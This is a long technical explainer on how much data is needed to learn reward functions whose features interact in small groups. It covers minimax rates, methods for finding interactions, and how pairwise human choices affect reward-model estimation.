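| Features in each part (m) | Parts (K) | Examples per part | Examples (n) | Growth in n if the target error halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 320 | 6,300 | 6 times |
| 2 | 190 | 1,000 | 190,000 | 8 times |
| 3 | 1,140 | 3,200 | 3.6 million | 11 times |
| 20 (no structure) | 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion (10^12) | 4,096 times |

The row for pairs has no separate allowance for single-feature curves, because a function of two features can include a curve for each of them.

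With pairwise structure, the number of examples needed falls by a factor of about five million. A group of 190 people could collect the data in one day if each person gave 1,000 scores. The advantage grows with the number of features. Going from 20 features to 40 raises the number of pairs to 780 and the number of examples needed to 780,000. Without structure, the number of examples needed rises from 10^12 to 10^22.

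If only ten of the 190 pairs matter and share the variance equally, fitting them takes about 10,000 examples. Identifying those ten pairs adds fewer examples than that, because the upper bound's term for identifying them drops to 0.01 at about 4,600 examples.

For a given number of parts, an equal split of the variance requires the most data. If a few parts account for most of the variance, the total error is lower for the same n. The amount of data needed also depends heavily on the total variance. If each part had variance one, the example counts in the three structured rows would be about 13,000, 2.6 million and 700 million. An error of 0.1 would then be a much stricter target, because the reward with 1,140 parts would have a standard deviation of 34.

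These figures ignore the theorem's constants, which differ from row to row. The constants depend on how many parts share a feature, which is one in the additive case, 19 for pairs and 171 for triples. They also depend on the size of the smallest part, which shrinks as K grows. The theorem doesn't give numerical values for the constants or for how large n must be before the bounds apply. In the table, pairs take 30 times as much data as an additive function, but the true factor could be quite different. Only enormous constants could close the gap between the structured rows and the last one.

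Overlapping parts make estimation harder. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension* (2023), when the number of features grows with the data, the covariances between the estimated parts can be an order of magnitude larger than their variances. Correcting the networks for bias solves this problem, and the corrected networks achieve the best possible rate in both the sample size n and the number of features d.

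### Interactions that are smoother than usual

So far, a pair has been harder to learn than a single curve because it has the same smoothness but more cells. Most of that extra difficulty disappears under a stronger smoothness condition. Ordinary smoothness with s = 2 means that a pair has bounded second derivatives. The stronger condition requires s derivatives in each direction at once, so for s = 2 the fourth derivative taken twice in x1 and twice in x2 must also be bounded. For a part with m features, the condition involves derivatives up to order s·m.

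Lin (2000), in *Tensor Product Space ANOVA Models*, proved that the best possible squared error under this condition is on the order of

[n/(log n)^(m−1)]^(−2s/(2s+1)).

This is the one-feature rate, except that interactions of order m effectively divide the sample size by (log n)^(m−1). The condition adds no demands on the single-feature parts and becomes stricter only as the order of interaction rises. This added strictness lets the model include more complicated parts without a much slower rate.

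Writing a function of two features as a sum of waves, with frequency j1 along one feature and j2 along the other, shows why. Ordinary smoothness limits a wave's size according to the higher of the two frequencies, so learning every wave up to frequency 100 requires estimating 100 × 100 = 10,000 coefficients. The stronger condition limits the size according to the product j1·j2. Only 482 combinations have a product of at most 100, compared with 100 waves for a single feature.

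At realistic sample sizes, the logarithm isn't negligible. If we ignore constants, Lin's formula for pairs with s = 2 gives a smaller error than the ordinary rate only above about 24 million examples. The constants could easily change this threshold. In the wave argument, for instance, the relevant quantity is the logarithm of the highest frequency the learner keeps, and this logarithm is only about a fifth of log n. With that factor included, Lin's formula gives a smaller error at any realistic sample size. So the rate certainly improves, but it is uncertain how much data this saves in practice.

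Keeping interactions low-order still matters under the stronger condition. Dai and Chien (2017), in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in Functional ANOVA Models with Derivatives*, give matching upper and lower bounds for each order, and point out that the logarithmic factor makes the model with all interactions impractical when d is large. With 20 features and a million examples, that factor is (log n)^19, or about 5 × 10^21, compared with about 14 for pairs. *Regression in Tensor Product Spaces by the Method of Sieves* (2022) finds the same pattern when only some features matter, where the power of log n depends on the number of relevant features and the total number of features enters only through log d.

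Dai and Chien also consider a learner that observes slopes, meaning noisy measurements of how fast the function rises along a feature. With such data for every feature, the squared error falls as 1/n for additive functions and as log(n)/n for functions whose features interact in pairs. Slopes are hard to get from people, however. An annotator could score two options that differ slightly in one feature, but the closer the options are, the smaller the difference in their scores is relative to the noise.

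Cho and Liu (2026), in *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space*, derive a separate rate for each part of the decomposition. Single-feature parts reach the one-feature rate even when the model also contains interactions, and the rate for an interaction part worsens by only a logarithmic factor with each additional order. A developer could therefore learn how length affects the reward, on average over the other features, before having enough data to estimate accurately how length interacts with tone. The proof assumes that the features are independent and uniformly distributed, which keeps the parts from overlapping.

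Whether people's preferences satisfy the stronger condition depends on how they combine features. The product of accuracy and relevance satisfies it for every s. If people instead judge an answer by the worse of the two, the reward is min(x1, x2). This reward has s = 1 in the ordinary sense because its slope never exceeds one in either direction. But where accuracy equals relevance, the effect of accuracy jumps from one to zero, so the mixed derivative is infinite there. The ordinary rate for pairs therefore applies, but the faster rate for mixed smoothness with s = 1 does not.

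## Can a learner find out which features interact?

A modeller may suspect that features interact only in pairs but not know which pairs. The fast rates for low-order functions are useful only if some method can achieve them without that information. The most direct approach is to include every possible group of m features and estimate each group's contribution from the data.

### Fitting every small group at once

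Kandasamy and Yu (2016), in *Additive Approximations in High Dimensional Nonparametric Regression via the SALSA*, do this with a form of kernel ridge regression. A kernel k(a, b) measures how similar two options are. The method estimates the reward of an option x from its similarity to the n options z1, …, zn in the data:

r̂(x) = α1·k(x, z1) + … + αn·k(x, zn).

The weights α minimise the average squared error on the observed scores plus a penalty for complicated functions. An exact solution is α = (G + λnI)^(−1)·y, where G is the table of similarities among the n options, y lists their scores, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

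The choice of kernel determines which functions the method can fit. A standard kernel compares options on all d features together, which allows interactions of every order and brings back the curse of dimensionality. SALSA's kernel compares them on one group of m features at a time and adds up the results. Let k_j be the similarity of two options on feature j alone. The similarity on a group is the product of the k_j in it, so it is high only if the options are alike on every feature in the group. Fitting with the summed kernel gives the same answer as fitting a separate penalised function for every group, by a 1950 theorem of Aronszajn. The method therefore has to find only n weights, however many groups there are.

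The sum could still be slow to compute, because 100 features form 75 million groups of five and the sum is needed for every pair of options. The Girard-Newton formulae avoid listing the groups. For pairs of features, (k1 + … + kd)² contains every product k_i·k_j twice, plus the squares, so subtracting the squares and halving leaves the sum over pairs. If two options have similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 on three features, listing the pairs gives 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, and the shortcut gives (1.6² − 1.10)/2 = 0.73.

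For larger groups, let p_i be the sum of the i-th powers of the similarities, and let E_m be the sum over all groups of m features, with E_0 = 1. Then

E_m = (1/m)·(E_(m−1)·p_1 − E_(m−2)·p_2 + … ± E_0·p_m).

Each sum can be computed from the smaller ones, so the total work is on the order of d·m² steps. For groups of five out of 100 features, that is about 2,500 steps instead of 75 million.

Kandasamy and Yu prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the squared error is at most on the order of

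d^(2m)·n^(−2s/(2s+m)).

The exponent of n is the best possible, but the factor in front is large. With 20 features, pairs and s = 2, the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only at about 64 billion examples, ignoring constants. The minimax calculation for the same case gave 190,000. The bound may be loose, since the proof doesn't show that SALSA needs that much data.

The bound also may not apply to the fast version of the method. That version works only if each group's kernel is a product of single-feature kernels, and Kandasamy and Yu don't know whether such products can cover all functions of ordinary smoothness s. The Gaussian kernel is such a product, and they prove that the error with it falls as 1/n, but only for extremely smooth functions.

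The learner doesn't need to know m either. SALSA starts with m = 1 and raises it until the error on held-out data starts to increase. In a simulation with 15 features and a target that was not low-order, the best m was small with few examples and larger with many. So a low-order model can be the better choice even when the target is not low-order, because it has less to estimate.

Kandasamy and Yu compared SALSA with 21 other methods on 15 real datasets. SALSA was best or nearly best on five, and in the top five on all but two, where it came sixth. Across 13 of the datasets, the procedure chose order m = 1 on one, 2 or 3 on six, and 4 to 9 on six. None of those 13 records people's preferences, so they provide little evidence about which order would suit a reward model.

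SALSA fits well without anyone specifying which features interact, but it doesn't identify the interactions, because it keeps every group in the model. In the earlier example with 20 features, including every group took about 19 times as many examples as fitting only the ten pairs that mattered.

### A prior over possible groups

Yang and Tokdar propose a Bayesian method that selects groups. It starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, which one can sample as follows:

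1. Draw the number of parts.
2. For each part, draw a group of features by including each feature with probability 1/d, subject to a cap on the group's size.
3. Draw a random smooth function of those features from a Gaussian process, a standard distribution over functions. Its height and the width of its bumps are also random.
4. Add up the parts.

Bayes' rule then shifts probability towards the functions that fit the data. The random widths let the method adapt to parts whose smoothness is unknown and varies from part to part. The modeller only has to set the maximum group size and the maximum number of parts.

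Yang and Tokdar prove that this method reaches their minimax rate up to powers of log n. Those powers matter at realistic sample sizes. With groups of up to three features and a million examples, one of them multiplies the error bound by about 190. The theorem bounds the error of the estimated function but doesn't guarantee that the method will find the right groups. Yang and Tokdar expect the computation to be feasible, but their paper is purely theoretical and includes no implementation.

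### Methods for preference data

Both of these methods learn from numerical scores. In *Learning Preference Models with Sparse Interactions of Criteria*, Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2023) learn from comparisons and don't limit the order of interaction, which they argue would exclude some very natural preferences. For example, someone who likes balanced options may prefer (0.5, 0.5) to both (1, 0) and (0, 1), which no weighted average can represent. Adding a bonus that depends on an option's lowest feature score can represent this preference, but with 20 features that bonus is an interaction of order 20.

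Their model is

r(x) = Σ_S w_S·φ_S(x),

where S runs over all groups of features. The modeller fixes φ_S in advance as, for example, the product or the minimum of the features in S. An earlier step has already rescaled each feature to show how attractive its values are to the person, so only the weights w_S are unknown.

If the person preferred A to B, the error on that comparison is the amount by which r(A) − r(B) falls short of a small margin δ, or zero if it doesn't. If the person was indifferent, the error is the absolute difference between the two rewards. The method minimises

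(sum of the errors) + λ·Σ |w_S|,

where the second sum covers only groups of two or more features, and all the weights must add up to one. A penalty on absolute values sets many weights to exactly zero. An interaction therefore stays in the model only if it reduces the errors enough to justify its penalty, while single features enter freely.

With 22 features there are over four million weights. Linear programming solved the problem exactly, but only for up to 17 features. The faster algorithm replaces each |w_S| with a multiple of w_S², solves the resulting problem, and repeats this with a heavier penalty on the weights that came out small. Each round solves for only about one unknown per comparison. In the first round, when φ_S is a product, a formula similar to SALSA's sums over all the groups at once, giving the similarity of options a and b as (1 + a1·b1)·…·(1 + ad·bd) − 1.

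Later rounds penalise different groups differently, so this formula no longer applies. The algorithm therefore computes every weight once, after the first round, and discards those close to zero. Herin (2025) warns in *Learning Preference Models* that too high a threshold could discard important interactions, while too low a threshold leaves too many to handle.

Herin and colleagues tested the method on 500 synthetic comparisons with 7 to 22 features. The largest problems took less than 450 seconds. For three of the sizes, they also report how often the fitted models reversed a preference in new data:

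| Features | Interactions of any size | Pairs only | Up to three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| 12 | 4% | 17% | 23% |
| 16 | 6% | 22% | 49% |

This comparison favours the sparse method, because the true rewards were sparse sums with no limit on the size of interactions. The 49% is no better than chance, probably because a model with all groups of up to three out of 16 features has 696 weights to fit to 500 comparisons. The noise was also small, with a standard deviation of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

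Five hundred comparisons were enough to learn high-order interactions because each interaction has a known shape, so the learner estimates one weight for it. The minimax rates are for interactions that can be any smooth function of their m features, which take far more data to estimate.

*Online Learning of Capacity-Based Preference Models* (2024) adapts this approach to comparisons that arrive one at a time, by updating the weights after each comparison instead of refitting the whole model.

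Herin, Perny and Sokolovska (2024), in *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making*, let the data determine the shapes as well. Each group S has its own kernel with a weight c_S ≥ 0, and the method minimises

C·(sum of the errors beyond a small tolerance) + ½·Σ ‖v_S‖² + λ·Σ c_S.

The middle term, in which v_S holds the coefficients of the part for group S, favours flatter functions. The last term removes groups by setting their weights to zero. The kernels make each part average to zero over each of its features, so the result is a functional ANOVA decomposition. The method learns from numerical ratings, though Herin and colleagues say it extends easily to comparisons.

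In a test on synthetic rewards with ten features and 140 noisy ratings, the mean absolute error rose from 0.026 to 0.082 as the largest true interaction grew from one feature to five. With additive rewards, the method selected no wrong groups, but with interactions of up to four or five features, 16–20% of the groups it selected were wrong. The method also missed some interactions, which these percentages don't count. When the largest true group had five features, the largest one it found had 4.2 on average.

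They also used six real datasets, each with four to seven features and 209 to 1,000 ratings. On one person's judgements of job candidates, their method's mean absolute error was 0.047, compared with 0.118 for a pairwise model and 0.201 for an additive one. On lecture evaluations, the errors were 0.124, 0.171 and 0.232. On the other four datasets, an additive or pairwise model did about as well or slightly better.

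The number of kernels doubles with each added feature, so this method can't handle many features in its present form. Among other remedies, Herin and colleagues suggest capping the size of the groups, which amounts to assuming that features interact only in small groups.

### Interactions that leave no trace in single features

To find the right groups, a learner needs enough data to tell them from the wrong ones and enough computation to search through the possible groups.

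The search is short if the interacting features also matter individually, as they do for r = x1·x2. A modeller with 1,000 features could test each one separately, keep the 12 that seem to matter, and then check only the 66 pairs among those.

This shortcut fails for r = (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − 1/2). Averaging over either feature gives zero, so both single-feature parts are zero. To adapt an example from Herin and colleagues, suppose a buyer prefers Ferraris in red and Porsches in blue, equally strongly, and likes the two makes equally. If all four combinations are equally common in the data, neither make nor colour alone predicts the buyer's ratings, so a method that adds one feature at a time has no basis for picking either. The modeller has to examine make and colour together, and with 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs.

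How much data this takes depends on the number of candidates. Among M irrelevant groups, the one that looks best by chance explains a share of about 2·log(M)/n of the variance in the scores. A real interaction stands out once it explains more than that. For yes-or-no features and an interaction that explains 1% of the variance, this gives:

| Features in the group | Possible groups among 1,000 features | Examples needed |
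|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 499,500 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 166 million | 3,800 |
| 5 | 8 trillion | 5,900 |
| 10 | 3 × 10^23 | 10,800 |

Groups of ten require only about four times as much data as pairs, but there are 5 × 10^17 times as many groups to check. Checking every triple takes about 6 × 10^11 multiplications, which a desktop computer can do in minutes. Checking every group of ten would take about 90 years on a machine that performs 10^18 multiplications per second.

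If interactions involve only two or three features, computation is not the main obstacle with a thousand features, though it could become one with a hundred thousand. These figures assume that each interaction has only one possible shape, as it does for yes-or-no features. For features that vary continuously, the learner also needs enough data to learn the shape.

### Choosing the questions

The search is this hard only when the data are fixed. Suppose the parity reward again depends on a group of features, now ten yes-or-no features out of 1,000. With a fixed dataset, the obvious method is to check all 3 × 10^23 possible groups. A learner who can choose the options could ask for the reward of one option, then change one feature at a time and ask again after each change. The reward changes exactly when the feature is one of the ten, so 1,001 accurate answers identify the group without any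 search.

*Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) develops a more general method, the sparse Möbius transform, to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. The method switches parts of the input on or off and records the output. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", for example, "never" and "fails" each make a language model's sentiment score more negative, but together make it much more positive.

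The transform expresses the output as a sum of terms, one for each group of inputs, and each term counts only when all the inputs in its group are on. This differs from functional ANOVA, which measures effects on average. The product x1·x2 is a single term here but has four parts in the ANOVA decomposition, although its order is two in both. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It queries a chosen set of on-off patterns and combines the answers into totals, so that each interaction contributes to exactly one total.
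2. It repeats the queries with various sets of inputs switched off. If a total contains only one interaction, it drops to zero whenever one of that interaction's inputs is off, which reveals the inputs involved. This works like pooled blood testing, where one test covers many people.
3. It subtracts the interactions it has found from the totals of other sets of queries. Some of those totals then contain only one interaction, and the process continues.

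Finding K interactions of at most m inputs each, out of d inputs, takes on the order of K·m·log d queries and computing time polynomial in d. The proof assumes that the interactions are scattered at random among the possible groups and, when answers are noisy, that all interactions have the same strength. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 interactions of any size, a version of the method that doesn't assume interactions are small recovered everything from about 100,000 of the 10^301 possible input patterns.

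For a reward with 20 yes-or-no features and ten interactions of at most two features, K·m·log d is about 60, ignoring constants. Without the assumption that only a few interactions matter, a learner needs at least 211 answers, according to a formula in Foucart and Shao's *Worst-Case Completion of Tensors with Approximately Few ANOVA Terms* (2026). They also show that 211 answers are enough if the answers are exact, there are no larger interactions, and the learner asks about a baseline option and every option that differs from it in one or two features. If each feature has five levels, the number rises to 3,121, out of 95 trillion possible options. Their algorithm computes on the full table of options, so in that case the computing would be far harder than collecting the answers.

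Answering the sixty questions is harder than it sounds, because a person would have to give an exact score to an artificial option each time, such as an answer that is accurate and polite but irrelevant, disorganised and without sources. Somebody would have to write these answers, and some combinations can't exist, such as a very short answer that covers every detail.

People also find it easier to compare options than to score them consistently. Under the Bradley-Terry model, measuring the difference in reward between two similar options to within about 0.1 takes around 400 independent choices, so 60 questions require 24,000 choices. One person can't give 400 independent answers to the same question, and pooling many people's answers measures an average of their rewards. Noise is a bigger problem for larger interactions, because isolating an interaction requires combining four scores for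 two features and 1,024 for ten.

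## What changes when the data are noisy choices between two options?

The sample sizes given so far apply when people give each option a numerical score, but most preference data record only which of two options a person chose. A choice carries less information than a score, so a learner needs more choices than scores, but the exponents in the rates stay the same. Choices also leave some parts of the reward undetermined, however many a developer collects.

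### How much one choice reveals

Let t = r(A) − r(B) be the difference in reward between two options. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person chooses A with probability p = σ(t). The log-likelihood of one choice is log p if the person picks A and log(1 − p) otherwise. Its slope as a function of t is 1 − p in the first case and −p in the second. The average squared slope, known as the Fisher information, measures how much one choice helps in estimating t:

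p·(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·p² = p(1 − p).

With n independent choices, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)). A choice gives the most information, 1/4, when the person is indifferent (p = 1/2). A direct measurement of t with noise of variance 1 has information 1, so it gives at least as much information as four choices.

| Difference in reward | Chance of choosing the better option | Information per choice | Choices for a standard error of 0.1 | Choices for a standard error of 10% of the difference |
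|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 430 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 | 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 950 | 240 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 2,200 | 250 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 15,000 | 600 |

If nearly everyone prefers A, a few choices are enough to show that A is better, but it takes many to show by how much. For a given number of choices, the percentage error in the estimated difference is smallest when the difference is about 2.4, where 92% of people choose the better option.

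The average information in a dataset can be read off from how often people agree. Two people who answer the same question independently agree with probability p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p). If a is the average agreement rate over all pairs, the average information per choice is therefore

(1 − a)/2.

An agreement rate of 70% gives 0.15, and one of 90% gives 0.05. More agreement means less information because the Bradley-Terry model measures reward in units of the noise. When people agree more, the rewards are further apart in these units, so an error of 0.1 is a stricter target relative to their spread.

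Each choice also involves two options, which makes up for some of the lost information. If the pairs are well mixed, n choices determine the rewards about as precisely as n·(1 − a) scores with unit noise. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it treats every pair as equally informative. In the earlier example with 20 features, the reward had a variance of one. If rewards are also normally distributed, two people would agree on about 64% of randomly chosen pairs, and replacing one score would take about 2.8 choices. The 190,000 scores needed for pairwise interactions would then become about 520,000 choices.

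Careless mistakes reduce the information further. Suppose a fraction f of the recorded choices are flipped at random. The recorded probability of choosing A is then p' = f + (1 − 2f)p, and the information about t becomes

(1 − 2f)²·[p(1 − p)]² / [p'(1 − p')].

Near indifference, p' is close to p, so the remaining information is about (1 − 2f)² times the original. A flip rate of 10% leaves 64%, and one of 25% leaves 25%. The loss is greater when the difference between the options is larger. At t = 3, a flip rate of 10% leaves only 24%, because most recorded choices of the worse option are now mistakes.

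Flips also make the agreement formula overestimate the information in choices. If everyone prefers A but 10% of the records are wrong, people appear to agree 82% of the time, and the formula gives an information of 0.09, although these choices carry almost no information about the size of the difference.

### Why the exponents stay the same

If the rewards are bounded and fewer than half of the records are flipped, using choices instead of scores in the cell argument multiplies the variance by a constant and doesn't change the bias. The best cell width therefore changes only by a constant factor, and the exponent of n stays the same.

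The constant can still be large. If rewards differ by up to five points, the least informative comparisons provide only 1/150 as much information as a direct measurement with unit noise.

Choices can't improve the exponent either. How well data can distinguish two similar reward functions depends on the squared difference between them. For independently drawn pairs, one choice provides at most half as much information for distinguishing them as one score with unit noise. The lower bounds on the number of scores needed therefore also apply to choices, and are at least doubled.

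Theorems for yes-or-no labels on single options agree with this. For example, Stone's 1994 rate for low-order functions also holds for logistic regression. Stone, Hansen and colleagues extend the approach, with its single-feature parts and interactions, to other quantities such as conditional probabilities and hazard functions in *Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling* (1997).

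Yang (1999), in *Minimax Nonparametric Classification*, proves more generally that, under mild conditions, the minimax rate for estimating the probability of a "yes" depends on the metric entropy of the class of possible probability functions, just as it does in regression. Bounded rewards correspond to probabilities that stay away from 0 and 1, so converting between rewards and probabilities changes distances only by constant factors. The entropy, and therefore the rate, is of the same order on both scales.

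### What choices cannot reveal

When people compare two responses to the same prompt, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels. To see what else follows, let z be the features of the prompt and y the features of the response, and split the reward into

r(z, y) = u(z) + v(y) + w(z, y),

where w contains every part that involves features of both. The difference between two responses y and y' is

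v(y) − v(y') + w(z, y) − w(z, y').

If w is zero, z has disappeared completely, so the reward ranks the same responses in the same order for every prompt.

Suppose a short response is better when a prompt asks for a phone number, and a longer one is better when it asks for an explanation of inflation. No additive function of the prompt's features and the response's features can represent this. The function needs at least one interaction between them, such as a term that depends on both the type of question and the length of the response. Values that depend on context in this way need a reward function of order at least two.

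An additive reward might be enough if a modeller adds a feature such as "has the length this prompt calls for". But computing that feature requires combining the prompt and the response, so somebody still has to specify or learn how the two interact.

The cancellation also reduces the number of parts to learn. With eight prompt features and 12 response features, a model with all interactions of up to two features has 211 parts. The constant, the eight single-feature prompt parts and the 28 interactions between prompt features cancel. That leaves 174 parts, of which 96 are interactions between a prompt feature and a response feature.

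Canceling prompt-only terms can help even when numerical scores are available. For example, raters may give higher scores to every answer to an enjoyable question. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare predicting each score with predicting differences between scores for the same prompt. They assume the model can represent everything except an arbitrary prompt-only term. This term adds an error to the first method's bound that more data don't remove, but it doesn't affect the second method.

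However, Lee and colleagues show that for weighted sums of features, either taking differences or predicting the scores directly can be more accurate. Two responses to the same prompt may have very similar features, so their differences can vary much less evenly than the features themselves, which makes the weights harder to estimate. Predicting the scores directly can then be more accurate if the prompt-only term is small.

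The bounds also distinguish between the number of prompts and the total number of responses. For a finite set of candidate functions, one term shrinks only as the number of prompts grows. More responses to the same few prompts therefore can't replace more prompts, which matters if the reward depends on context.

Comparing responses to different prompts would, in principle, reveal u(z). Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require the prompts to match. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how rewards are distributed, mixing prompts makes annotators choose the better option more often, because the rewards being compared are further apart on average. In their experiments, mixing prompts improved the fitted reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were of similar quality. But those experiments used another reward model in place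 of human annotators. People may find it much harder to judge whether a recipe answers its prompt better than a poem answers a different one.

### Theorems for pairwise data

The simplest case is a weighted sum of d features. With pairwise choices, the best possible squared error is on the order of d/n, the same as with numerical scores. If only K of the weights are nonzero, Yao and colleagues prove that it falls to

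K·log(d/K)/n.

Error here means the squared error in the estimated reward difference, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. The upper bound comes from fitting every possible set of K features and keeping the best, which takes far too long when d is large. A practical alternative penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. It achieves K·log(d)/n if the feature differences in the data are sufficiently varied; otherwise its guarantee is only √(K·log(d)/n).

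The reward is a weighted sum of features, which can be any known functions of the option, including products. With 1,000 original features, a modeller could list all of them and all 499,500 products of two different features. If only 12 of these 500,500 terms have nonzero weights, the formula gives a squared error of 0.01 at about 13,000 choices, compared with 50 million without sparsity. The theorem therefore covers pairwise data and low-order interactions together, as long as the modeller knows the shape of each interaction.

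Both figures ignore constants, which matter here. In the upper bound for K nonzero weights, the constant depends on the inverse square of the smallest p(1 − p) that the assumptions allow. The constant is about 1,300 when no two rewards differ by more than one point, and exceeds two million if differences can reach five points. These are worst-case guarantees, and the method may need much less data in practice.

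For arbitrary smooth rewards, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove that the squared error of a neural network fitted to pairwise choices is at most on the order of

n^(−s/(d+2s)),

up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is half of Stone's, so reaching a given error takes the square of the sample size. With 20 features, s = 2 and a target error of 0.1, the requirement rises from 10^12 to 10^24, ignoring constants.

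Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The rewards are bounded, so the information per choice can't fall to zero.
- For each response, the reward is a smooth function of the prompt, and the prompts have a probability density.
- There is a finite list of possible responses, and the comparisons connect all of them.

The finite list is a poor match for a language model, which can write a practically unlimited number of responses. The bound also grows with the square root of the list's length.

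The slower rate seems to come from the proof, not from the use of choices. Luo and colleagues split the error into a part due to limited data and a part due to the limited size of the network. For the first part, they bound the largest random error over every network in the class, which falls at best as 1/√n. But only networks close to the true reward matter, and their random errors are smaller. For the second part, they use a bound proportional to the difference between the true reward and the closest network. The likelihood is roughly quadratic near its maximum, so the loss is closer to the square of that difference. If both parts could be squared, the bound would have Stone's exponent.

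Sun and colleagues obtain that exponent by a different route. For bounded rewards of smoothness s, they show that a suitable neural network's error in predicting choice probabilities falls as n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors. They measure this error with a version of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which behaves like a squared error here. Each comparison involves two options, but d is the number of features of just one because the same network scores both. The conditions on the network's weights and training are like those in Schmidt-Hieber's theorem. Converting probabilities back into reward differences magnifies the error by roughly 1/(p(1 − p)), so large differences are again hard to measure.

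None of these three papers proves a rate for low-order rewards whose parts can be any smooth functions. Stone's 1994 theorem covers such functions, but for labels on single options. It can be applied to pairs, however, by treating each pair (x, x') as a single item with 2d features and the choice as its label. The log-odds are

r(x) − r(x').

Subtracting one reward from the other creates no interactions between the two options. If r is a sum of parts with at most m features each, so are the log-odds, and the theorem gives a squared error on the order of n^(−2s/(2s+m)). Averaging the estimated difference over all x' then recovers r up to a constant. When the options are two responses to the same prompt, the prompt's features appear only once in the list, and the same argument recovers everything except u(z).

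This argument requires the pairs to cover the possible feature combinations reasonably evenly, as they would if both options were drawn independently from a well-spread population. It also assumes a fixed number of features and gives no constants. But it shows that pairwise data do not in themselves prevent a learner from benefiting from low-order structure.

### Which pairs to compare

Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding ten points to the scores of both A and B leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data can't show how A and B rank against C and D. When each option has a separate score, the comparisons have to link all the options, directly or through a chain.

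Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. Take two candidate reward functions f and g. Connectivity compares how much they disagree about the pairs in the data with how much they disagree about the responses on which the developer will use the reward model:

λ = smallest value of (average squared disagreement about reward differences in the data) / (variance of f − g over the responses of interest),

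where the minimum runs over all pairs of candidate functions and the variance is taken within each prompt. If λ is zero or close to it, two functions can fit the data almost equally well and still give quite different rewards. The bound on the squared error is proportional to 1/λ.

Assuming low-order structure can only increase λ, because it leaves fewer candidate functions to tell apart. For example, two yes-or-no features give four possible options, 00, 01, 10 and 11. People compare 00 with 01 and 00 with 10, but nobody sees 11. If the features may interact, the reward of 11 could be anything, and λ is zero. If the reward is additive, the two comparisons are enough, because the effect of changing both features is the sum of the separate effects. But these comparisons can't show whether the reward is in fact additive.

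The same condition applies to reward models with adjustable parameters. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the error in the parameters falls as √(d/n), where d is now the number of parameters. Their result covers nonlinear models but requires every small change in the parameters to affect the reward difference for some pairs in the data. This is impossible when there are more parameters than comparisons, as is usual for large neural networks.

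Pukdee and colleagues also computed connectivity for real datasets. They took 10,000 preference pairs from each of four public collections and fitted weighted sums of the internal numbers of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all the fits on pairs from one of the collections, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's choices as the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10^−4) | Accuracy |
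|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

A pair's margin is the size of the difference between its two rewards. SHP has the smallest margins but the highest connectivity, and it did better than the two safety-focused collections. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins and the second-highest connectivity. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only four datasets, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test questions.

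Developers often create pairs by generating N responses to a prompt, asking a judge to pick the best one, and pairing it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that raising N increases margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen responses all come from the top of the range and those in the middle are seldom compared. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are easy to get and generating responses is the main constraint.

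Building pairs this way also changes the reward that the fit recovers. In the simplest version, the judge makes no mistakes and the rejected response is a fresh random draw. For a large set of responses without ties, their formula then becomes

(N − 1)·log F + a constant that depends on the prompt,

where F is the fraction of responses that a given response beats. Suppose one response beats 90% of the others and a second beats 50%. With N = 2, their recovered rewards differ by 0.6. With N = 8 they differ by 4.1, although the responses and the judge's opinion of them are the same.

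The recovered reward ranks responses correctly, but it may not have the same interactions as the original. If the true reward is x1 + x2, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, then F = (x1 + x2)²/2 for the lower half of the responses. The logarithm of F contains log(x1 + x2), which isn't additive. So even if people's values are additive, the way a developer collects the pairs can add interactions to the function the reward model has to learn.

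### Why ranking is easier than estimating values

If the true difference between two options is 1 and the estimate is 0.3, the estimate is far off but the ranking is right. In general, a pair is ranked correctly whenever the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the true difference.

For example, if rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, and rewards have a standard deviation of one, estimates with an error of 0.1 in each reward rank 97% of random pairs correctly. With an error of 0.5, they still rank 85% correctly. For 20 features that interact in pairs with s = 2, reaching the larger error takes about 4,200 choices and reaching the smaller one takes about 520,000, ignoring constants. A developer who only needs a rough ranking therefore needs far less data.

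Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins on synthetic data with 16 items. They replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, so that no two options were nearly tied. The fitted models then ranked pairs more accurately, particularly when trained on few comparisons. Most of the gain came from pairs whose original rewards were close.

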